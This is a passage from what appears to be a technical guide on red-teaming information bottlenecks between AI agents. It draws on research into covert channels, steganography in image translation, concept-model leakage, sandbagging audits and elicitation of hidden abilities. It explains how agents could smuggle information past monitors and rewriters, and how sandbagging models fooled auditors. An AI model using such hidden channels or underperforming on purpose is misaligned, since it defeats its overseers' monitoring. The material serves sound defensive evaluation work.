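The same average could hide a few successful matches. If 2 of the 20 cross-play combinations reached 75% and the other 18 stayed at 25%, the average would still be 30%, but two pairs of agents that had never trained together would be leaking most of the payload. The evaluator should therefore publish the whole grid, which still represents only five independent training runs, however many trials went into each cell.

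Strangers could score higher than a low cross-play average, because the agents in the grid had no reason to look for a convention that a stranger could guess, just as self-play agents have no reason to pull the 0.9 lever. To bound what separately trained agents would do, an evaluator should reward the red team for succeeding with strangers, for example by changing each agent's partner throughout training and using new partners in the final test. If the deployed agents keep their histories, the test should also last as many rounds as they would interact in use, because they may learn each other's habits.

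### What copies of one model share

The levers in Hu and colleagues' game have no names, so players can tell them apart only by the rewards they give. Words also carry associations. "North" may suggest cold and "south" warmth, and two agents might make the same associations without any prior interaction. If the agents are copies of one model, they start with all the same associations, so the "strangers" in the grid may already have a common basis for interpreting messages.

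Language models do show shared preferences of this sort. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions in which players score by choosing the same option as a partner they cannot talk to. They took the questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their index is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so players who choose at random score 1. When the instructions were to coordinate, the results were:

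| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On a question with five options, a score of 2.24 would mean two players match about 45% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help, and one model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in the list. That habit helps two agents match only if they see the options in the same order.

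These games test whether two agents make the same choice, whereas a sender and receiver must agree on what several different messages mean. High scores therefore do not show that two copies could pass a payload, but they are a reason to include copies of the same model in the grid.

Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that models may also share associations that no reader would notice. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it generate data that never mentioned animals. A student model trained on the data sometimes acquired the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts the explanation Cloud and colleagues proposed, which is that training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's if both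 models start from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initial weights, which suggested that shared initial weights might be necessary.

Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models, which come in versions with different initial weights and different orders of training data. Teachers generated number sequences, and the researchers compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

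| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer occurred in every row, so it does not require shared initial weights, but it was far stronger between copies of the same model. The medians leave out students that did not beat every control, which overstates transfer in the lower rows. In a second model family, OLMo, the median was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 for the others, and sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage.

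Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for copies when the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities contain much more information than the finished text, so the results from number sequences are more relevant to agents that exchange messages.

The strength of the effect also depends on the set-up. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the results may differ because of the models or training settings used.

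Nief and colleagues also found that the prompt mattered. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% when it had the same general instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none. An evaluator who tests copies of a model should therefore use the deployed system's prompts, since shared associations may not appear under others.

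Subliminal learning is only indirect evidence about bottlenecks. The student acquires one fixed preference by training on thousands of examples, while the receiver in the four-value example must recover a new value from each report without changing its weights. The result is more directly relevant when designers train one agent on another agent's transcripts, because that training is a separate route for information to pass between agents, and a test of single messages would miss it.

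Two copies of the same model do not always form the strongest pair. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire one, and that swapping the roles of two models could greatly change the result. In their experiments with next-token probabilities, a teacher built from a different model transferred more than one built from the student's own model in 13 of 30 pairs. A low rate between copies therefore does not rule out a high rate between different models.

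### How a test can underestimate ordinary agents

A red-team exercise lasts for days or weeks, while companies may train and run their agents for much longer. The extra training matters most if progress is sudden. Tang and colleagues measured transfer between teachers and students built from successive stages of Pythia's original training. In the experiments with number sequences, transfer stayed weak through the earlier stages and then rose sharply, at different times in different models. If bypass develops in the same way, the results of a test that ends before the rise would not predict it.

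The number of runs matters as well as their length. Suppose any run, whether red-team or ordinary, has a 5% chance of finding a workable convention. An evaluator who trains one pair will probably miss it. But if 100 organisations train their own agents independently, the chance that at least one pair finds it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The evaluator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the convention at least once. Rewarding bypass directly should make the convention more likely to appear in each red-team run than in an ordinary one, so fewer runs should be needed, but how many fewer is unknown.

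More capable models can exceed a bound measured with weaker ones, even without being trained to bypass the bottleneck, so a team that switches to stronger models can't rely on the old rate. Some of Dineen and colleagues' untrained pairs came close to perfect recovery, while a weaker model stayed near chance.

Ordinary agents may also use routes that the test left out, such as the message board through which supposedly isolated agents communicated in METR's August 2026 report. A red-team pair confined to the approved message cannot reveal such a route, however well it performs. A pair that starts with a fresh memory also cannot show the effect of the shared experience that agents accumulate over months of working together.

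### Hidden information in image translation

Ordinary training can also produce hidden messages that nobody wants. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found an example in a system trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded the networks for generating realistic images and for reproducing the original photograph after converting it to a map and back.

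The reconstructed photographs included details that were not visible in the intermediate maps. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the roof was plain grey on the map. Chu and colleagues found that the first network stored details of the photograph in variations of the map too faint for people to see, and the second network used them to reconstruct the photograph.

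The first network corresponds to the sender in a bottleneck test, the second to the receiver, and the visible map to the sanctioned content. Training did not directly reward hiding information in the map, but the networks could hardly have met its aims otherwise. Many photographs would produce the same map, since a map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A receiver that received only the visible map could not determine which photograph to reproduce.

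The receiver also adapted to the sender. As training progressed, Chu and colleagues could make the receiver produce a photograph of their choice with ever smaller changes to a map. Joint training made the receiver more sensitive to faint signals, so neither network had to find the convention alone.

The signal was fragile. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range spoiled the reconstruction, and so did saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. This is weak evidence that a rewriter would stop language agents, because the networks had not been trained with the defence in place. The same was true of the first pairs that Dineen and colleagues tested with a rewriter.

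### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied a similar problem in *concept bottleneck models*, which make predictions in two steps. The first part of the model takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and estimates whether certain named concepts, such as black wings, are present. The second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. A person can then inspect the estimates to see why the model made its prediction, as long as each one carries only the information its concept's name suggests.

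Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the estimates can carry information beyond the concepts themselves, even when the first part never sees the final task. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. They then removed every four and five, so both concepts were false for every image. The second part had to say whether the digit was odd or even. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the true concepts allowed only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

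This happened because the first part gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. An image that looked slightly like a four got a higher probability than one that didn't, so the two numbers contained some information about the digit's shape, which the second part learned to use.

This case matters for bottleneck tests because only the receiver adapted. In the simple model from the section on building the pair, accuracy rises with s × r, where s is how often the sender follows a convention and r is how often the receiver does. The digit experiment corresponds to a sender with a small, accidental s and a receiver trained until r was high. Ordinary agents might end up in the same situation if one learns from a long record of the other's reports.

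Joint training had a larger effect. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. Each concept was true half the time, and they gave the model only two of them. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The answer is yes if both are true, no if both are false, and depends on the missing concept if they differ. Half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases are of this mixed kind, so a quarter of the comparisons between a positive and a negative case are ties. Each tie counts as half, which gives an AUC of 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on the true values achieved exactly that. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so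 its two estimates must have carried information about the third concept.

Giving agents an approved place for extra information may not keep that information out of their ordinary messages. Chu and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for image translation, in which an extra channel would hold what the map cannot show. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a third, unlabelled slot to their concept model. The slot did not consistently take up the missing concept, and the two named estimates still carried information about other concepts.

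*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each part of the representation to predict its concept but does not stop it from containing anything else. In the worst case, one part could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement. A content check for agents has the same flaw if it verifies that a report includes the required facts but not that it excludes everything else. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty when a part of the representation cannot be predicted from its concept. Such a penalty is harder to apply to prose, because the same facts can legitimately be worded in many ways.

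*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) identifies several causes of leakage. One is an incomplete set of concepts. For example, a model might recommend cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts do not cover, so the model may learn to encode that information in its estimate of the tumour's appearance. The other causes are representations with too much capacity, weak training on the concepts, and a second part of the model whose design does not suit the task.

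Parisini and colleagues also describe a design that rules out leakage. The first part gives only yes-or-no answers, and the second part trains on the true concepts instead of the first part's estimates. The answers then can't carry extra information through degrees of confidence, and the second part can't learn patterns peculiar to the first part's estimates. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic about yes-or-no answers alone, because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless ones could together reveal more about the data than expected. The two findings are compatible, because Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true concepts contain as leakage.

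*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that leakage does not directly affect a model's performance, so the usual scores do not reveal it. Even a specialised score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, using one training run for each. Three had scores between 0.052 and 0.108 for extra information about the task, and the fourth had 0.002. The fourth predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its information bypassed the concepts despite the low score. An evaluator who finds nothing in the agents' messages should therefore still check the rest of the system.

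Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. When he reduced the number of concepts on a dataset of bird photographs, models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy than others. He considers leakage acceptable if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts.

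That argument may apply to a bottleneck meant to make decisions easier to follow, but not to one meant to keep something secret, because the leaked information is then what the bottleneck must block. The argument also suggests why designers might tolerate hidden information in ordinary agents, or even select for it by keeping whichever version performs best.

### What carries over to language agents

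The clearest lesson from both kinds of model concerns incentives. Let X be what the receiver needs to know for its task and S the sanctioned content. If the receiver needs X exactly, the sanctioned content leaves

H(X|S)

bits missing, and the receiver can get them only by some other route. In image translation, the missing information was everything in the photograph that a map leaves out. In the four-value example, the facts about the article reveal nothing about the direction. If the receiver's task depends on the direction, 2 bits are missing, and if it does not, none are.

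An evaluator can measure this incentive before training a red-team pair. Suppose the receiver must send a delivery van to the right part of a town, and it succeeds 50% of the time with ordinary reports and 90% of the time when the evaluator openly tells it the direction. If both agents share the reward for success, they can gain up to 40 percentage points by getting the direction past the bottleneck, and ordinary training may push them towards doing so. If telling the receiver the direction makes no difference, ordinary training gives them no incentive to get it past the bottleneck, although a change of task could create one.

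The numbers from these systems do not apply directly to language agents. The networks in image translation passed each other thousands of continuous values, and training could calculate how a small change in each value would affect the reconstruction. Jointly trained concept models have the same advantage. Language agents exchange discrete words and usually have to be trained on whether a message succeeded, which is a much weaker signal. In image translation, another network judged whether the maps looked realistic during training, but nothing checked them for hidden information, as a monitor might check agents' messages. However, language agents begin with far more shared knowledge than two untrained networks and can reason about what a partner is likely to understand.

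The digit experiment also suggests a way to measure ordinary agents directly, by leaving the sender unchanged and training a separate decoder on its reports. If the decoder beats the baseline, the sender's normal messages already carry the payload, and a partner with enough experience of them could learn to use it. This test requires no assumption about how a red-team pair compares with ordinary agents, but it covers only the sender's current behaviour, so the evaluator has to repeat it after further training.

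## Checking that the red team is strong enough

The bound on ordinary agents, O ≤ R + e, is useful only if e is small. Here e is the gap between the rate the red team's search reaches and the best rate its pair could achieve. The evaluator can't measure e on the bottleneck itself without already knowing that best rate, but they can test the red team on a similar problem where it is known. The results indicate the red team's *elicitation strength*, which is how close its methods and budget bring a pair to the best achievable rate.

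### Planting a channel of known capacity

A *planted channel* is a path of known capacity that the evaluator builds into the test system without telling the red team. Suppose the payload is one of 256 equally likely values, or 8 bits, and every report ends with a reference number between 0 and 255. The sender chooses the number, and the content check ignores it. The system delivers the number in some reports and blanks it in the rest. The receiver can see whether the number is there, so the capacity per message is 8 bits multiplied by the share of reports that keep it. Keeping the number in 1 report in 80 gives a capacity of 0.1 bits per message, 1 in 16 gives 0.5, 1 in 4 gives 2, and keeping it in every report gives 8.

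The pair still has to discover the channel, so the plant also tests whether the red team can get both agents started.

The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding whether a pair has found the planted channel. A simple rule is to count the channel as found if the pair's bypass rate rises above the baseline and drops back when the evaluator closes the channel. Recording the size of the drop also shows how much of the channel's capacity the pair was using. For example, a pair that gets 1.5 bits per message from a 2-bit channel has recovered 75% of its capacity. If the rate exceeds the planted capacity, the pair is also bypassing the real bottleneck by a route the evaluator didn't plant.

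People who have found one planted channel will look for the next, so repeated attempts by the same team are not independent. Attempts by different people, or by fresh training runs of an automated procedure, come closer to being independent. Some test systems should contain no planted channel, to measure how often the team reports a channel that does not exist.

### From ten attempts to a detection limit

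Suppose the red team makes ten attempts at each capacity, with these results:

| Capacity per message | Attempts that found it | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 0.5 bits | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 2 bits | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 8 bits | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

The detection limit is the smallest capacity that the team finds reliably. If "reliably" means in at least 90% of attempts, the smallest tested channel that meets this threshold on the observed counts is 2 bits, and the limit lies between 0.5 and 2 bits.

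A rough calculation suggests that the red team would find 90% of channels with a capacity of about 1.5 bits. The odds of a find rise from 1:9 at 0.1 bits to 6:4 at 0.5 bits, so they grow 13.5-fold when capacity grows fivefold. If they keep growing as the same power of capacity, they reach 9:1 at about 1.5 bits. This estimate rests on 20 attempts and an assumed curve, so the evaluator should plant more channels of 1 to 2 bits before relying on it. Even the perfect score at 2 bits is compatible with a true detection rate of 69%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the red team would have to find the channel in 29 out of 29 attempts.

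Whether the detection limit is low enough depends on the tolerance. In the four-value example, a receiver that gets 0.1 bits per message is right about 42% of the time if its errors are evenly spread. That is 17 points above chance, more than three times the 5-point tolerance, and this red team missed a channel of that size in nine attempts out of ten. If the red team found nothing in the real bottleneck, that would therefore be weak support for the claim. An evaluator should plant channels that would take an ideal receiver to 30%, 35% and 45% accuracy, and strengthen the red team until it finds the smallest one.

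Small channels are hard to find because the training signal is weak early on, and a smaller channel makes it weaker. If each agent at first uses a 5-point channel only 10% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.05 points, and it takes about 3 million trials for that gain to reach two standard errors.

### Models that hide an ability behind a password

The closest published evidence on how well evaluators find planted behavior comes from single models with hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password revealed the full ability, so they knew how much there was to recover. They then tried to recover it without the password on four kinds of task: code generation, mathematics, multiple-choice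 questions and critiques of faulty code.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden ability in three of the four tasks. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of it, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered the ability in the other subjects as well.

Training with rewards but no demonstrations was less dependable. It recovered most of the ability in coding and critiques, but only if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak model that rarely found a right answer, so there was little for training to reinforce. A model locked into producing random tokens did not recover at all.

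A red-team pair that starts from scratch with only a reward is in the same position as the locked model in mathematics. This is another reason to train both agents on a scripted convention before introducing rewards.

Hofstätter and colleagues followed this work with *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities in models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), summarising that study in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. They also report that steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity while it runs, failed.

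Le and colleagues then tested a different kind of steering on three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. They set the activity along a chosen direction to the value it has when the model is unlocked, instead of adding a fixed amount. This recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to how the researchers had applied steering. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the edit had covered about 60% of the distance to the unlocked value, and then rose steeply. Someone who tried a weaker edit would have seen no progress and might have given up on the method.

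The new method needs a few examples of unlocked behaviour, which Le and colleagues obtained for the released models by using the password. An evaluator looking for an unknown channel has no equivalent way to get such examples. The method also failed on models with a different protection, circuit-breaking, which reroutes internal activity every time the model runs.

### A blinded audit

In these experiments, the people looking for a hidden ability knew that it was there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) removed that advantage. One group of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) unless the prompt contained a trigger, and three were normal. A second group of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, without knowing how the first group had made them.

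The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, but they could not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They cleared a model that was underperforming on many tasks and accused all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

| Method | Result | Reason |
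|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed the broad underperformer and raised false alarms | It had learned to imitate a real weaker model, while two normal models had odd habits such as double negatives |
| Prompting for better performance | Did not separate the two kinds of model | Prompts raised some normal models' scores by as much or more |
| Detecting deception from internal activity | Picked out the broad underperformer, but the auditors did not trust it | Double negatives and repeated answer options set off false alarms |
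| Training on other tasks | Worked on the broad underperformer only | The other model underperformed on just one task |
| Training the models not to refuse requests | No improvement | Refusals almost disappeared, but the hidden ability stayed hidden |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Recovered the hidden ability in both underperformers | It also improved some normal models |

The auditors ran out of time to try the last method on the only task where the second model was underperforming, a set of computer-security exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on those exercises after the game, the model's accuracy rose by 35 points. A calibration therefore applies only to a particular team with the tools and time it had. A red team that found every 2-bit channel in a month may miss them in a week.

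Supplying the trigger raised the same model's accuracy by only 13 points, so most of the 35 points must have come from something other than removing the underperformance. A trained red-team pair's rate can likewise overstate what ordinary agents could do.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one audit team are too few to estimate detection rates. The other five models came from a trial game with simpler models and 40 person-hours of auditing. In that game, the auditors caught one of the two underperformers, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the normal models. The makers had based one of those underperformers on instructions to do badly, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. In the final game, the makers used a real weaker model as the template, and the same auditors did much worse.

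### Why planted channels may be easier to find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a hidden behaviour affects how hard it is to detect. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, in four ways each, producing 56 models. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged over the sets of tools it could use, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same behaviours. The easiest group had learned them from documents describing the behaviour, while the hardest had learned them from sample conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess.

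Easy plants can also mislead an evaluator about which methods are good. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* raised the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. On the hardest group, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it. A red team that chose its methods by their results on easy plants might be no better prepared for a difficult channel.

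Planting a behavior in a model can leave traces in its internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models with planted facts, habits or preferences. Each model's activity differed from the original model's in a way that hinted at what had been planted, even when the model was reading unrelated text. An investigator with access to these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than one that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

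Behavior added late in training may also be easier to undo. In a toy task with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

Planted channels have further weaknesses. The evaluator can calculate the capacity of the reference number because it is a single, clean path, but a real leak may consist of many faint cues spread across the wording. A field that exists only in test systems also looks out of place, and a red team that expects planted channels will look for fields like that. Finally, the evaluator can't plant a kind of channel that nobody has thought of.

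All this makes the detection limit optimistic. A team that finds a planted 2-bit channel could still miss an unplanned one of the same size, although a team that misses the planted channel would probably miss the unplanned one too. Taylor and colleagues think that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than ones that come to do so by accident, which is some evidence in the other direction. An evaluator can't know in advance which applies.

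One partial remedy is to weaken the bottleneck instead of adding something to it. If the system has a rewriter, the evaluator can let a known share of reports skip it. The extra information then travels in the wording, as it might in a real leak, but the evaluator no longer knows the exact capacity. Another partial remedy is to ask people outside the red team to design plants that are as hard to find as possible.

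The calibration should cover the whole red team, including how it chooses and uses its tools. In *AuditBench*, the investigator didn't use one of its tools at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Testing that tool separately would have shown what it could find, but not that the investigator usually wouldn't use it.

### Whether fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate

An evaluator can't try every possible prompt on a language model, so the worst behaviour found by prompting is only a lower bound on what some prompt could bring out. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tests whether changing the model itself gives a more cautious estimate. Engineers use the same reasoning when they test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use.

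They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Each had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology. They saved the model at eight points in training for each of eight unlearning methods, and added one version that other researchers had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five searched for effective prompts, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

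For the best version from each of four unlearning methods, the scores on a multiple-choice test of the knowledge were:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

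The original model scored 70%, and guessing gives 25%. An evaluator who tried only prompts on the first model would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone, when most of it was still there. The last model resisted tampering best, but it had also lost much of its ability to write fluently.

Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then tested an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of them had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. It gave too low an estimate for the other five.

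Attacks that worked in similar ways tended to succeed on the same models. The two fine-tuning attacks that trained on biology papers had a different pattern of results from all the others. Each model has 11 scores, one for each attack, but three combined scores accounted for 89% of the variation. An evaluator who tries 11 methods and gets 11 low success rates therefore has less evidence than 11 independent tests would provide, and would do better to choose a few methods that differ in kind.

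For bottlenecks, this supports building the red-team pair by fine-tuning where possible. If a fine-tuned pair reaches only a low rate, a clever prompt is less likely to do much better. But all 65 models came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most are successive stages of the same training runs, so they are not independent. The experiments also tested recall of knowledge that was already in the model, which fine-tuning brought out with at most 128 examples. To bypass a bottleneck, a pair also has to learn a new convention, so fine-tuning can fail for reasons that did not arise in these experiments. Prompted pairs have sometimes done very well, as Dineen and colleagues' did, so an evaluator should report the better of the two approaches.

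### Plotting the bypass rate against effort

A single bypass rate doesn't show whether more effort would have raised it. The evaluator can find out by plotting the rate against training budget, model size, number of runs and length of interaction.

For training budget, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) offers a model. It reports that a language model's success rate on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the computing used. In the form given by *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve is

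R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Here C is the amount of compute used, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute that gives half the total rise, and B sets how steep the rise is.

Suppose a pair's bypass rate starts at 0 and approaches 20 points, with C_mid at 1,000 training steps and B equal to 2:

| Training steps | Bypass rate |
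|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 points |
| 300 | 1.7 points |
| 600 | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points |
| 3,000 | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 19.8 points |

A red team that stopped training after 300 steps would report a rate well within the 5-point tolerance, even though training for 600 steps would have shown that the bottleneck fails.

Extrapolating such a curve is risky. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the upper plateau usually appears only after more training than most projects have the compute for. In mathematics, predictions from the earlier part of the curve were very reliable up to twice the compute already used, but they varied more in coding and planning. A red team should therefore not claim to know the rate at ten times its compute budget. The formula also describes tasks a model can already do some of the time, so a pair that has no convention yet may stay at chance much longer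 than a smooth curve suggests.

To test the effect of model size, the evaluator can use the same procedure to train pairs from small, medium and large versions of one model. If their bypass rates are 1, 2 and 4 points, even the largest model is within the tolerance, but the trend suggests that a larger one could exceed it. Larger models may also learn a convention in fewer steps, so it helps to plot a separate training curve for each size.

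The plot for the number of runs should show each run as its own point, because an average would hide a pattern like that of Claude Opus 5, which succeeded in only a few of its games. A claim about the best achievable rate depends on the run with the highest score, but choosing the highest of many scores also selects for luck. If 20 pairs have learned nothing and each takes a test of 100 trials, the best will score about 33% on average, which is above the 30% limit. The evaluator should therefore retest the best pair on new trials and use the second score.

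If the agents keep their histories, the evaluator can plot accuracy after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 messages. If accuracy is still rising at 1,000 messages, the results do not support any claim about longer use.

### When the curve goes flat

If the bypass rate stops rising, the pair may have reached the limit of what the bottleneck lets through, or the search may be stuck, and the curve can look the same in either case.

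*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, is optimistic about plateaus. It suggests that when a run climbs to a sensible accuracy and levels off, the model has usually learned what it can, and changing the settings to get more mostly wastes computing. Training typically makes a group of several attempts at each task, and the guide suggests checking their rewards in the logs. If the attempts in each group start getting identical rewards early on, training has lost its signal. If their rewards still differ but the average has stopped rising, the model has reached its limit.

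This check does not work well in the four-value example. A pair that has learned nothing still guesses right a quarter of the time, so the rewards still vary without carrying any useful signal. Training a separate decoder on the sender's reports is more informative because it can show that only the receiver is stuck.

Other work gives reasons to distrust a plateau:

- In *BroRL* (2025), a language model had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem left its scores flat and then lowered them over about 134 hours. With 512 attempts per problem, the model passed those scores in about 98 hours.
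- *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) concerns PPO, a widely used algorithm for learning from rewards. With standard settings, agents stopped improving after fewer than ten billion interactions. With over a million copies of the environment running at once, they kept improving up to a trillion. Changing one setting, the size of the update made after each batch of experience, was enough to cause a plateau or end one.
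- Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a search problem that a model never solved at the start. Training had nothing to reinforce, and methods with more detailed rewards or incentives for variety did not help. When they added easier versions of the problem, the model eventually solved the hard one with the same algorithm.

In all three cases the task allowed much better performance, but the training limited the results. None of the cases involved two agents learning a convention, and having to learn one adds another way for training to stall.

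### Checks that separate a stuck search from a robust bottleneck

The evaluator can test a plateau by opening a planted channel partway through the run. If the pair starts using the channel about as quickly as fresh pairs do, its training can still find channels, and the plateau is more likely to be due to the bottleneck. If the pair ignores a channel that fresh pairs find easily, its training has stalled, and the plateau is little evidence that the bottleneck works.

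**A different method** should differ in kind from the first, because more runs of the same algorithm with slightly different settings are likely to fail for the same reasons. If results from reinforcement learning have levelled off, the red team can try prompting, a central learner that gives both agents the same strategy, or fine-tuning on scripted examples. Le and colleagues' work also suggests varying how strongly a method acts before abandoning it.

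**A warm start** begins with a pair that has succeeded under a weaker restriction. Suppose pairs trained from scratch against a rewriter stay at 26% accuracy. The red team first trains a pair without the rewriter until it reaches 95%. It then applies the rewriter to 10% of the reports, lets the pair adapt, and raises the share in steps to 100%. If the pair ends at 50% accuracy, the earlier pairs plateaued because their search got stuck, and the bottleneck has failed. If accuracy drops at every step and further training never restores it, the bottleneck is a better explanation for the plateau. Like Prakash and Buvanesh's easier problems, a warm start gives the pair some reward from the beginning.

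A warm start can also fail, because the convention that works best without a rewriter may be impossible to adapt to one. The red team should therefore try several starting pairs with different conventions. Given Dineen and colleagues' results with a rewriter, it should also train some pairs under the full restriction throughout.

A second, independent team should have the same access and budget as the first but no knowledge of its methods or results. If the second team reaches a much higher rate, the first levelled off because of its own limitations. If both teams level off at the same rate using different methods, it becomes more likely that something in the bottleneck limited them both.

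When the teams find several separate routes, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 8 routes and the second finds 6, including 4 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, there are 12 in total. The teams have found 10 different routes between them, so about 2 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every route is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Teams tend to find the same easy routes and miss the same hard ones, as the similar results of many attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments suggest, so the true number of missed routes is likely to be higher than the estimate.

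## Deciding when to stop and what a failure to bypass shows

A red team that has found no bypass can always train one more pair, so it needs a reason to stop other than success. If it stops when its time or patience runs out, its failure may mean very little, because a weak or short search can miss a bypass that exists.

### Testing against the tolerance

A test that finds no significant leak does not show that the bottleneck works. In the four-value example, suppose the receiver is right in 31 of 100 trials. A common analysis would assume that nothing leaks and test whether the receiver does better than 25%. Luck alone would produce 31 or more correct guesses about 10% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. But 31 correct guesses are also compatible with a long-run accuracy of almost 40%, far above the 30% limit.

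This kind of test also rewards evaluators for collecting little data. With only 20 trials, a receiver whose true accuracy is 40% will fail to reach significance about 60% of the time.

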